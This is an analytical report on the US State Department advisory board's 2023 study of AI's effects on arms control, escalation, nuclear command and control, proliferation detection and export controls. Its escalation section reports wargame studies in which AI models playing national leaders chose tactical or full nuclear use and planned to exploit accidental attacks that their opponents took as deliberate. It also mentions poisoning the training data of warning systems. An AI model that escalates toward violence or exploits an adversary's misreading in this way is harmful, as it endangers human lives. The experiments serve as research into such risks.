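# The US State Department advisory board's 2023 report on artificial intelligence and arms control

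## The advisory board, the request of October 2022 and the year of study

The *Report on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* is a study by the International Security Advisory Board (ISAB), a panel of experts that advises the US Secretary of State. The study covers what these technologies mean for arms control, for efforts to stop the spread of weapons, and for checking that states keep their agreements. The board approved it on 31 October 2023, and the State Department released it on 16 November. It is 68 pages long, according to Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023). Its main message is that the Department needed "fundamental changes" to handle artificial intelligence (AI). The board also warned about particular weapons, saying for example that AI "is likely to lower barriers to biological and chemical weapons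 development".

The findings and recommendations fall into seven categories. According to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov's summary of the Department's announcement, these include nuclear weapons and proliferation, biological and chemical threats, autonomous weapon systems (which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action), global supply chains and trade, responsible state behaviour and human rights, and uses of AI in intelligence.

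The executive summary lists the board's formal recommendations to the Department under the heading "Recommendations". The body of the report contains further suggestions that the board did not include in that list. Neither the recommendations nor the suggestions are US government policy.

### The board and the weight of its advice

ISAB works under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the 1972 law on panels that advise federal agencies. Each panel needs a charter, and ISAB's lasts two years unless the Department ends or renews it. The State Department announced a renewal on 2 June 2023, in the middle of the AI study, in *Renewal of International Security Advisory Board Charter* (2023). It had announced the previous renewal in July 2021, in *Renewal of International Security Advisory Board Charter* (2021), so without a new charter the board would have ended around the middle of 2023, before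 finishing the study.

The board's legal basis has changed in a way that bears on its membership. In a charter from about 2012, the State Department relied on a provision specific to arms control, found in the U.S. Code under *General authority of Secretary of State*. The provision allows the Secretary to set up a "scientific and policy advisory board", and a majority of its members must have technical expertise in arms control and have distinguished themselves in physics, chemistry, mathematics, biology or engineering. In the 2023 notice, the Department instead cited the general statute on its organisation and the federal regulation on advisory committees.

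The board that studied AI would probably have struggled to meet the older test. Cooper (2022), in *Bonnie Jenkins Announces Members of International Security Advisory Board*, listed 22 members with their jobs. A few, such as Gigi Kwik Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University and Julie Fischer of the research foundation CRDF Global, worked in science or public health. Most were scholars of international relations, former diplomats and officials, or arms control specialists from think tanks and advocacy groups. None of the listed jobs was in a computer science department or at an AI company. This is not surprising for a board that usually deals with treaties and nuclear policy, but it meant that much of the technical knowledge of AI had to come from the people the board consulted.

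The Belfer Center, the Harvard research centre where board member Eric Rosenbach was co-director, described ISAB as "reconstituted following a period of dormancy". The board's opening programme covered arms control, emerging technology, and the security effects of climate change and scarce resources.

Under the board's charter from about 2012, members without a full-time government job received the daily equivalent of the top step of GS-15, the highest grade on the ordinary civil service scale, for the time they served. Full-time government employees on the board received only their salaries and travel costs. The board was to cost no more than $287,000 a year, plus the time of two or three staff. All members had to hold a Top Secret clearance.

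The board advises the Secretary of State through its sponsor, the Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security. During the study, Bonnie Jenkins was Under Secretary and Antony Blinken was Secretary. Under the older charter, the Under Secretary also appointed the members and the chair, could dismiss them at will, and named the official who ran the board's meetings. If those terms still held in 2022, the Under Secretary who requested the study also chose the people who would write it and passed the result to the Secretary.

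That charter described the board's duties as "advisory only" and did not require the Secretary to follow the advice or even reply. The influence of an ISAB report therefore depends on whether someone in office wants to use it. The board had an advantage over an outside think tank because a senior official had asked for the work and led a bureaucracy that could act on it. Relying on a sponsor was also a weakness, since most of that interest is lost when the sponsor leaves office.

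### What arms control meant in 2022

Arms control aims to limit the number, kind or use of weapons, usually by agreement between states that remain rivals. Disarmament goes further and eliminates a class of weapons. Nonproliferation aims to stop more states or groups from acquiring nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. All three depend to some degree on verification, which means checking whether a state is keeping its agreements.

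The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) between the United States and Russia shows how verification can work. The treaty capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. Each government declared what it had and where, notified the other of changes, and let in inspectors who could check the declarations against the actual missiles and bombers. Satellites provided much of the remaining information. This method suits objects that are large, few and hard to move unseen, but it suits software badly. A trained AI model can be copied in minutes, and a drone that needs a human operator may look just like one that does not.

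Nuclear arms control was also faltering when Jenkins made her request. New START was the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals and was due to expire in 2026. The introduction to *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*, an Arms Control Association interview with Assistant Secretary of State Mallory Stewart, explained that Russia refused to discuss returning to compliance or a successor treaty while the United States supported Ukraine. In February 2023, two months into the board's consultations, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. China had no treaty with the United States limiting its nuclear forces, which were much smaller but growing fast, and Stewart's bureau was still trying to start talks on reducing nuclear risks.

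Eleven days before the request, the Commerce Department had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Six weeks after the request, on 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought systems that write text and computer code to the general public's attention. Jenkins therefore posed her questions before most officials had used such a system, and the board held all its consultations after the release.

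### The request of 18 October 2022

Jenkins's request gave the board eight tasks on what AI and associated technologies would mean for arms control, nonproliferation and verification. The request is dated the same day as a board meeting in Washington. The State Department had announced the meeting in its *International Security Advisory Board (ISAB) Meeting Notice* (2022) and closed it to the public because the agenda included classified matters.

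The request went well beyond treaties and inspections. Jenkins also asked about crisis stability, escalation, and command and control. These terms need some explanation because much of the danger in the subject relates to them.

A confrontation between nuclear powers has crisis stability when neither side sees an advantage in striking first. Even a leader who does not want a nuclear war has a reason to strike first if they believe that the other side is about to attack and that waiting would mean losing the country's own forces. The rival can reason the same way. Anything that makes weapons easier to find and destroy, or that shortens the time for a decision, can increase the pressure to strike first. AI might do both, for instance by identifying mobile missile launchers in satellite images and by speeding up conventional fighting. It might also reduce the pressure, if better analysis of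 warning data let officers rule out a false alarm sooner.

Escalation is the growth of a conflict in scale or violence. It can be deliberate, or it can be inadvertent, when error, misreading or haste leads to an escalation that neither side intended. People who discuss autonomous machines facing each other at close quarters are usually thinking of the inadvertent kind. Nuclear command and control covers the people, procedures and systems through which leaders receive warning of an attack, decide on nuclear use and send orders. A mistake there could start a nuclear war that nobody survives, which is why proposals to keep a human in charge of those decisions have drawn more agreement than most ideas in this field.

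Jenkins explicitly asked the board about these matters, so they were within its brief, and the report can fairly be judged by its answers.

### A year of consultations

An eight-member study group did the work. Its chair was Shirley Ann Jackson, a physicist who had led the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the 1990s and then Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Jackson already knew the board. An archived State Department page, *International Security Advisory Board (ISAB)*, shows her in a group photograph with Hillary Clinton, then Secretary of State, and William Perry, a former defence secretary.

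The group held twelve dated consultation sessions between December 2022 and September 2023. It heard from government officials and people from the national laboratories that design and maintain US nuclear weapons. It also heard from OpenAI and from Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies.

Jenkins had asked for the report by April 2023. The board approved it at the end of October, about six months late. The delay probably helped the report. OpenAI released GPT-4, a far stronger model than the one behind the first ChatGPT, in March 2023, and the group would have had a few weeks at most to consider it if it had finished on time. The US government was also setting its own policy while the group worked. The Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023, and in February the State Department issued the first version of its Political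 Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text that other states could join.

All members present on 31 October voted for the report. The State Department's *International Security Advisory Board (ISAB) Meeting Notice* (2023) had announced that the meeting would be closed, again because of classified business, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much members argued, which passages they disputed or what they softened to reach agreement.

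### How good is the evidence?

The main text of the report has a single footnote. This is not a serious fault in an advisory paper, whose authority is meant to come from the people who signed it and the briefings they received, but it makes the findings hard to check. For example, the board wrote that AI was likely to make biological weapons easier to develop. Readers cannot trace that claim to an experiment, a briefing or a published estimate, so they cannot tell whether it was based on test results or on the shared impression of well-informed people. The report lists the people the group consulted but does not connect any of them to a particular claim. The findings are best read as expert judgement from 2023, and where the board made a factual forecast, later evidence should count for more than the board's judgement.

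The list of witnesses includes no foreign officials. This matters because crisis stability and escalation depend on how an adversary will interpret a move, and the group relied on American accounts of Russian and Chinese thinking, though some were no doubt very good. Inviting Russian officials in the winter of 2022 would have been awkward, but the group could more easily have invited officials from allied governments, several of which were then deciding whether to support the Political Declaration.

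The list also omits campaigners for a treaty banning autonomous weapons, though they were easy to find. Human Rights Watch (2023), which has long called for such a treaty, published a review of the Pentagon's revised directive in February 2023, while the sessions were under way. The organization accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having policies and processes in place but judged the directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security problems of these weapons. The study group could have heard this case in an afternoon, even if it went on to reject it.

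One member of the study group, the political scientist Michael Horowitz, had a direct stake in the question. He was director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office when Jenkins announced the board. *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024) records an event hosted by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Washington think tank that published the record. Allen said Horowitz joined the Defense Department in April 2022. Horowitz was still there in January 2024, by then as a deputy assistant secretary of defense, so he held a Pentagon post throughout the study.

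The post covered autonomous weapons policy. The Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), came from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, where Horowitz worked, and he explained it to the press. In Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023), he called the revision "not a major policy change" and pointed out that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon system. Months earlier, before the study began, he had told the same outlet that the directive's basic approach was sound.

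None of this was hidden. Cooper gave his Pentagon title in the published list of members, which also included serving officials from the office of the US Trade Representative and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. The charter from about 2012 expressly allowed members with full-time government jobs. Horowitz also knew the subject better than almost anyone else the Department could have appointed, and he was one of eight members of the study group and 22 on the board. There is no sign that he steered the text. But the usual description of the board as "outside experts" is not quite accurate for this study, and this matters for its advice on autonomous weapons. Where that advice matches the Pentagon's existing policy, it supports the policy less strongly than the same advice would have if it came from a panel that had listened to the policy's critics and did not include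 someone who helped make it.

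## Advice of October 2023 on autonomous weapons, nuclear command and escalation

The board's advice on autonomous weapons matched the Pentagon's policy, including its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The board advised the United States to keep to that standard and resist calls to require "human control" instead. It also preferred two existing efforts, the Political Declaration and a series of talks in Geneva, to a new binding treaty. Governments had held the talks for about ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty from the early 1980s that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers.

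### Human judgment and human control

The phrase about judgment comes from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, number 3000.09. The directive requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise that judgment. It does not require a person to approve every attack or to be able to stop a weapon after launch. For example, a ship's captain who understands a defensive gun and the waters around the ship can switch the gun to automatic and let it select incoming missiles without violating the directive. The directive limits this freedom somewhat by requiring realistic testing, training for operators and, for many systems, approval by senior officials before development and again before use in the field. It sets no minimum amount of judgment, because the Pentagon holds that the right amount depends on the weapon and the setting.

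"Control" suggests a more continuous hold over the weapon while it is operating. The board objected on page 26 of its report that the word could put precision-guided weapons in legal doubt. For example, armed forces have for decades used missiles that steer themselves after launch and that the crew cannot call back. They generally endanger fewer bystanders than the unguided bombs they replaced. If a treaty required human control until impact, a lawyer could argue that these missiles violated it, and a state that wanted to comply might return to cruder weapons.

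Governments were arguing about the same point in Geneva in May 2023, while the study group was still meeting. Boulanin's *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security* describes the dispute. The chair of the talks proposed that those responsible for an autonomous weapon must be able, "where feasible, to interrupt, disable or otherwise control" it, as necessary to comply with the law of armed conflict. The United States and Britain answered that the law did not require anyone to be able to interrupt a weapon, and that the proposal set a higher standard than other weapons had to meet. The governments settled on vaguer wording, which says "control" is needed to uphold compliance with international law. Austria regretted the loss of the word "human". The United States had accepted a text containing the word "control" five months before the board approved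 its advice.

Among supporters of a treaty, Austria and Mexico came closest to an answer at the same session. They were defending a different passage, which required weapons to be predictable and explainable, against the objection that existing law contained no such terms. They replied that existing law should not be a reason to refuse new requirements, since the convention exists to develop the law further. The same reasoning applies to the board's argument. Present law may well permit a missile that nobody can call back after launch, but that does not settle whether future law should let software choose whom to attack.

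The chair's draft addresses the practical worry about guided weapons better than the speeches by the treaty's supporters did. Its phrase "where feasible" would exempt a missile built without any means of recall. The draft also described autonomous weapons as those able to "identify, select, track and apply force to targets without further intervention", which excludes a missile fired at a target that a pilot has already chosen.

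A defender of the board could reply that both exceptions are narrower than they look. Lawyers would dispute whether a recall link was feasible when the manufacturer had left it out to save money or resist jamming. Some long-serving weapons also select their own targets, such as anti-radar missiles that can home in on whichever radar switches on. But a treaty could exempt those weapons by type. The argument on page 26 is therefore a weak reason to have no treaty, though it does show that the definitions need careful drafting.

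The better case for the board's preference is political. Simon Cleobury of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy made it a month later in a paper for RSIS, a graduate school in Singapore. He argued that the main military powers do not want limits on the weapons they can build, and that a treaty without those powers would have little effect. Moving the talks to a forum that votes by majority would probably produce an agreement that none of the key states joined. Parties would also need some way to check each other's software, which requires openness that is hard to get when trust is low.

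All of this is plausible, but the Geneva talks have the opposite defect, because they work by consensus and any government can block a text. In May 2023 the chair's draft contained rules on responsibility, on investigating incidents and on reducing the risk of unintended attacks. Russia and India objected to parts of them, and Boulanin found that only a reference to training operators remained. The board chose the Geneva talks and a non-binding declaration, neither of which could bind the United States against its will. That suits a panel advising the US government, but it gives other states less reason to find the advice persuasive.

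### When to hand a decision to a machine

On page 28 the board weighed the reasons for and against delegating decisions to machines, and distinguished conventional from nuclear weapons. It reasoned that delegation becomes harder to justify as the harm a mistake could do increases. A ship under attack by a swarm of missiles may be lost if a person has to approve each shot. A mistaken shot may kill people, but it will rarely destroy a country, as a mistaken nuclear launch could.

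By this reasoning, delegating a decision to a machine is worthwhile only if the gain from speed is greater than the probability of an error multiplied by the harm it would cause. In an invented example, the gain from speed is 1 unit and an error causes 100 units of harm, so the machine must err in less than 1% of cases. If an error causes 1,000,000 units of harm, the machine must err less than once in a million cases.

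The second standard is also far harder to prove. To be 95% confident that a machine's error rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 trials without a failure, because a machine with a 1% error rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through them all. For an error rate of one in a million, the tester needs about three million trials, which would take more than 8,000 years at one realistic test a day. Simulation is faster, but it tests the machine only against attacks that its testers imagined.

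A weakness of the rule is that people make mistakes too, so the machine's error rate should be compared with that of the officer it would replace. If the machine erred less often, the case for delegation would be stronger the more serious the consequences of an error. The board's conclusion therefore depends on nobody being able to show that a machine is better at rare, extreme decisions. That condition seems to hold for nuclear war, because there are no real cases to learn from and an adversary would try to make a real one look unfamiliar.

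The gain from speed may not stay at 1 either. A government that fears a first strike gains a lot by reacting at once, which is why the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system meant to ensure retaliation if its leadership died. The United States gains much less because its missile submarines would survive a first strike. The argument on page 28 is therefore most convincing for countries with secure forces.

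### AI in nuclear command and control

The board accepted that AI could gather and summarise information in nuclear command and control while a human made the decision. But it called limiting AI's role in this area "particularly important" (page 41).

That limit is not among the formal recommendations, even though it concerns the most dangerous use of AI that the board considered. The board may have thought the matter settled, because the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. The State Department also does not run the nuclear forces. But it does negotiate with other governments, so the board could have formally recommended that it seek the same promise from them.

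Summarising is also harder to separate from deciding than it sounds. A president with ten minutes to respond to a warning cannot read the raw data from radars and satellites. If software has sorted the data, ranked the explanations and drafted the options, it has shaped much of the decision before a human makes it. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) raise this concern about the language models now entering defence work in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use, but that the models could still influence the assessments and options leaders see.

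*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the Pentagon's strategy for a joint command network linking forces on land, at sea, in the air and elsewhere. AI is meant to organise and analyse the incoming information so that commanders can act faster. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications into the same plan. This would not break the board's limit, since a human would still make the nuclear decision, but software built to speed up conventional fighting could end up close to that decision.

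Cleobury proposed a stricter rule in his paper for RSIS. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each promise never to use AI in their nuclear command, control and communications, and the Council would then endorse the promises in a resolution. Outsiders could not verify compliance with either this rule or the board's limit, but Cleobury's rule is easier to state and leaves less room for argument about what counts as a decision. It would also rule out the gathering and summarising that the board was willing to allow.

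### Routes to inadvertent escalation

The board traced the danger of inadvertent escalation to four causes: shorter decision times, too much trust in machines, poisoned data, and untested systems that militaries deploy for fear of falling behind. Researchers have since run several experiments that vary in how relevant they are to the board's account.

Decision times are already getting shorter in conventional war. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the US military reportedly used its Maven targeting system in the 2026 war against Iran to give commanders information within minutes that had once taken hours or days. An opponent facing such fast forces has to decide faster too, or authorize lower-ranking officers in advance to fire. Either choice leaves less time to find out that a warning was false.

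Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how AI models behave when time runs out. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention, then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to full nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Nine games were open-ended and twelve had a deadline.

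GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. On a scale where 1,000 is full nuclear war, its median peak escalation was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. Claude's median peak was about 850 with or without a deadline, so the effect did not hold for every model. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because the deadlines were built into the stories of particular scenarios.

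This result should also be applied to the board's worry with caution because the deadlines did not shorten the time the models had to think. They meant only that the game would soon end and that a losing side would stay the loser. The models' situation was more like that of a leader with one last chance to avoid defeat than that of an officer with four minutes to interpret a radar screen, which was the board's main worry.

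Payne's treatment of accidents is closer to inadvertent escalation. The simulation sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one. It disclosed the accident only to that model, so the opponent saw what appeared to be a deliberate attack. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because an accident replaced a less violent choice. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, but that figure reflects the rate Payne set and is not an estimate of how often real forces would have such accidents.

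In the study, 95% of the games included tactical nuclear use. By contrast, Jensen and colleagues found that models chose nuclear use in less than 2% of their answers about escalation, and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, 76 of them about escalation, and asked every version of each question five times, for about 380,000 answers in total.

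The two designs explain much of the gap. Payne's long game gave players many chances to cross the nuclear threshold. It also gave them a contest to win and, in some scenarios, a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single choice with no consequences. In their study, adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option significantly increased nuclear choices in three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Changing the country that the model advised had a larger effect: the average rate was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Neither study put people through the same scenarios, so neither can show that AI models escalate more readily than human leaders. Developers have also since replaced many of these models.

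The best evidence on trust in machines is mildly reassuring. Kahn and colleagues, who include Michael Horowitz of the board's study group, asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to judge whether a plane was friendly or hostile. The cadets usually then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. A comparison group of 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries had done the same task in 2022. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the comparison group. Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

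They also reported that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high. The number of trials they counted is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people who had the right answer from the start and kept it. Still, too little trust can also be deadly. When the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the researchers say, the ship's computer system had identified the plane correctly and the crew overrode it under stress.

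The cadets answered a survey for a little course credit, in conditions very different from those facing an officer on a night shift during a crisis. The experiment is evidence against the idea that soldiers will follow a machine blindly whatever their training. It provides little evidence about what happens when a system has been right a thousand times in a row, and earlier research cited in the study found that people make more of these errors with highly accurate systems.

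None of the three experiments tested poisoned data, so they provide no evidence for or against the board's concern about it. The concern is reasonable. An adversary who slipped false examples into a warning system's training data could cause it to miss a real attack or report a false one, and the error might stay hidden until a crisis.

Laboratory experiments cannot test whether fear of falling behind makes governments rush, but they do show what a rushed military could miss. Jensen and colleagues found that a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of them, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A buyer who asked each question once could approve a system because of a lucky answer. GPT-5.2 would have looked restrained to anyone who tested it only in Payne's open-ended games. The board was therefore right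 to treat haste in testing as a danger in itself, even if nobody has shown how often militaries rush their testing.

### Talking to China

The board advised starting with unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, and suggested that the two countries could share research on AI safety. Unofficial talks suit a subject on which neither government has settled its position. Scientists and retired officials can explore an idea without committing anyone to it, and can find out whether the two sides mean the same thing by a term such as "human control". But they cannot make promises for their governments, so the talks matter only if serving officials listen to the results.

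Fujimoto and Benz note that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, like the board, urged talks with China in 2023. Fujimoto and Benz describe confidence-building measures as a possible step while countries are still working out their own AI policies. These measures reduce risk through openness and cooperation, without limiting weapons.

The permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation, is a Cold War precedent for shared safety research. The United States began installing these locks in the early 1960s and told the Soviet Union about the idea. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans, so helping a rival to prevent one was in the American interest.

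The board recognised that AI is a harder case than warhead locks, because making Chinese systems safer may also make them more capable. A lock does not make a warhead more accurate or powerful, but research that stops a targeting system from mistaking a bus for a missile launcher also makes it better at finding missile launchers, and a commander who trusts the system will use it more. By helping China make its systems safer, the United States could also strengthen forces it might one day have to fight.

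The board's reasoning about delegation suggests how to decide what to share with China. A mistake that started a nuclear war would harm both countries, so the benefit of fewer Chinese errors probably outweighs the help to China's military. This applies to methods for testing warning systems against false alarms and to rules for keeping a human in the nuclear decision. For software that aims conventional weapons, the case for sharing is much weaker because China would keep most of the benefit.

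Agreed ways of explaining an accident would be even more like the old locks, because they would add nothing to either side's weapons. They would not be foolproof, since a government might be tempted to exploit the impression an accident made on its opponent, as some models planned to do after escalating by accident in Payne's games.

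## Advice of October 2023 on proliferation, export controls and expertise

The board saw a clear benefit in AI, which could help the United States find a secret nuclear weapons programme earlier. Governments and inspectors have mostly watched for the production of fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that makes a bomb explode, because it takes large plants that give off detectable traces. But by the time such a plant is running, a government has usually spent years and a great deal of money on it. The board hoped AI could find fainter signs from an earlier stage, when a civilian programme starts to turn military.

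### How early detection would work

Researchers at the US national laboratories were already working on using AI to detect proliferation. *Report on Next-Gen AI for Proliferation Detection Workshop* (Borders, Glenski and colleagues, 2021) describes their methods. Angela Sheffield, a co-author, managed the government programme that paid for much of the work and later served as a subject expert for the board's study.

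The researchers drew on data as varied as scientific papers, construction permits, sequences of search queries, and readings of radiation, heat and sound near nuclear sites. One team used 638 keywords in several languages to collect 931,295 papers, then linked each paper to its authors, locations and funders to map who had nuclear expertise.

None of these data shows intent alone. A country that enriches uranium may want reactor fuel, and one that hires explosives specialists may be opening a mine. Doing both is more suspicious, especially if the specialists then stop publishing. Borders and colleagues report that the most promising approach is to fit the data into a model of how a weapons programme proceeds, instead of letting an algorithm search for patterns unaided. Experts set out the steps and the traces each would leave, and the software estimates which step best explains the evidence.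 Andrew Hollis of North Carolina State University tried a version of this on a series of underground explosives tests, inferring the likely sequence of activities from records of the equipment in use. Applied to a foreign programme, the method would look for the point when work moved to a step that only a weapon requires.

In *Anticipating Technical Expertise and Capability Evolution in Research Communities*, Horawalavithana, Ayton and colleagues (2023) tried to forecast such changes from publications. They trained a model on nuclear science papers from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on papers from 2020 and 2021. Each test scored how high the model ranked the right answer against 200 random alternatives. A model that always ranked it first would score 1, and one that always ranked it second would score 0.5. The model scored 0.93 at predicting a scientist's institution, 0.48 for co-authors and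 0.22 for the subject the scientist would work on. The subject is probably the most useful prediction for spotting a weapons programme. Chinese collaborations were the hardest to predict.

The test also covered ordinary scientific careers and included no known weapons programme. The larger of the two nuclear datasets kept only scientists with at least 20 papers in seven years, so it would tend to leave out people who moved into secret work early. A halt in publishing can be a sign of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were building a bomb because their papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing.

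Earlier warning might make sanctions work better because a government has less to lose by giving up a programme it has barely begun. The government may also still need foreign parts, which other countries can refuse to sell. In slides for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation R&D, her office in the Energy Department, Sheffield similarly writes that early indicators give the United States more options for intervention.

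This has two difficulties. Early evidence is usually weaker, and sanctions need the support of other governments, which will want proof. The country may also not have decided yet whether to build a weapon. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe "hedging", in which a state builds its technical ability under a legal civilian programme and postpones the decision. Software can't detect a decision before the state makes it, but it could show how quickly the state could act on one.

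### The problem of false alarms

Because weapons programmes are rare, even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has 200 civilian nuclear programmes and that 2 of them are secretly diverting material to weapons. If a detector catches 90% of the diverters and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent programmes, it will produce about 2 true alerts (90% of 2) and 10 false ones (5% of 198). Any given alert therefore has only about a 15% chance of being true.

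A second check helps a lot if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If it has the same error rates and both checks must agree, the expected number of false alerts falls from 10 to about 0.5, and about three in four of the remaining alerts are true. But the two checks together miss 19% of the diverters instead of 10%. In practice the errors would often be related. For example, a country developing reactors for submarines might look suspicious in its publications, purchases and satellite images.

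The 90% is also hard to measure well, because there have been few real weapons programmes to test a system on. Data can be scarce even at a friendly site. In one project that Borders and colleagues describe, researchers surrounded a research reactor in Tennessee with sensors and tried to infer its power level, but they had only five events when it ran at partial power. In another project, construction permits that mentioned excavation helped to predict alerts from radiation sensors, but the link may have been a coincidence.

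Sheffield told the workshop that decisions in this field have "no room for error and little tolerance for false positives". Emma Hague, a data scientist in the Energy Department's intelligence office, said that analysts usually prefer a tool that misses as little as possible, which tends to mean more false alarms. Both can be right, because they had different uses in mind. A tool that narrows 200 programmes to 12 saves an analyst a lot of work even if 10 of the 12 are innocent, but a government that imposed sanctions on all 12 would do serious harm.

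The board's claim is therefore sound if analysts use AI to decide where to look, but weak if an alert is supposed to justify action. The claim also went beyond the published evidence. Five days after the State Department released the board's report, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California (CNS, 2023) wrote that hype about AI had "yet to yield significant empirical research" on the technology's good and bad uses in this area.

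### Treaties with less intrusive inspection

The board hoped that better intelligence could allow treaties with less intrusive inspections (p. 45). Governments dislike letting foreigners into their military bases, which has often held up agreements. If the United States could check a rival's forces using satellite images and other data, it could ask for fewer visits, and the rival might be more willing to sign.

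Allison and Herzog give grounds for the serious objection that AI may help states hide weapons work more than it helps others find it. Assembling a weapon, unlike producing the material for it, can take place in small laboratories that would not stand out in satellite images. Language models could replace some of the specialists whose recruitment might reveal a programme, and 3D printing could replace some of the imported parts. Companies steadily improve these tools for commercial reasons, while detection has tended to improve in jumps after a failure. Inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991, for example, and governments responded by giving them wider powers.

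Allison and Herzog express this as a state's ability to evade detection minus the world's ability to detect it. They start evasion at 20 and detection at 50, so detection leads by 30 points. At an invented rate of doubling every two years, evasion would overtake an unchanged detection score in less than three years. The starting values are assumptions, and Allison and Herzog say the index is not a forecast. They also cite Montgomery, a more optimistic scholar who doubts that states will find it easy to build new technologies into a nuclear programme. They reply that general-purpose AI is already so common that most states will have people who can use it.

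The objection is strongest for treaties that ban a country from building nuclear weapons, because a single hidden workshop matters. The board's hope is more realistic for treaties that limit large objects such as missiles and bombers, though satellites still cannot count the warheads inside a missile.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, already uses AI to sort open-source information and review surveillance footage, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, its summary of a January 2025 workshop. But AI cannot replace inspectors or recommend conclusions about whether a country is complying, according to the same summary. This is consistent with using AI to direct inspectors' attention, but gives little support to doing without visits.

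### Biological and chemical weapons

The board wrote in its executive summary that AI is "potentially likely" to lower the barriers to developing biological and chemical weapons, its main finding on those weapons. In the body of the report it wrote "likely", the firmer version, which Nextgov quoted. "Likely" means that the board expected this to happen, whereas the wording in the summary commits it to almost nothing.

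In the best-known experiment on AI and chemical weapons, in 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used software that normally helps to find safe medicines to search for toxic molecules instead. Within six hours it produced about 40,000 candidates, including known nerve agents. The researchers made none of them. The experiment showed that software can speed up the search for dangerous compounds, but a weapon-maker would still have to obtain the ingredients, make the substance without being poisoned and find a way to spread it.

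Later evidence on biology is mixed. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, covers practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% on the test. Models were therefore already better than most specialists at answering this kind of question.

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether such knowledge helps people do laboratory work. It gave 153 novices laboratory tasks resembling steps in work with viruses. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the other group. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and the researchers' best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times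 as likely, but the range of uncertainty included no benefit.

So few people finished the trial that it could not have detected a moderate effect. Its models are also more than a year old and have been replaced by much stronger ones. It provides little evidence about trained scientists working for a government, who could make better use of the advice. Still, it is better evidence than the board had, and it suggests that in 2025 practical skill remained a large barrier for beginners. In *Generative AI and WMD Nonproliferation*, Bajema (2024) calls the belief that a digital technology would hardly affect the physical side of weapons programmes a misperception. She is probably right about the long run, but the physical steps are still a good place to stop a weapon-maker, for instance by having companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders.

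### Export controls and rented chips

The State and Commerce departments both license sensitive American exports. State controls weapons and military equipment through the US Munitions List, while Commerce has its own list of "dual-use" goods, software and knowledge, which have both civilian and military uses. The board was concerned about the overlap between the two lists, which AI makes worse. The same image-recognition program can count cattle or find tanks, and a small change for a military customer may move it from one list to the other. A company that misclassifies its product can face heavy penalties.

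The board also pointed to a gap in the October 2022 chip controls. A Chinese company that could not buy the most advanced chips could still rent them from a cloud provider and use them over the internet, because no chip would enter China. Rented chips are nearly as useful as purchased ones for training an AI model.
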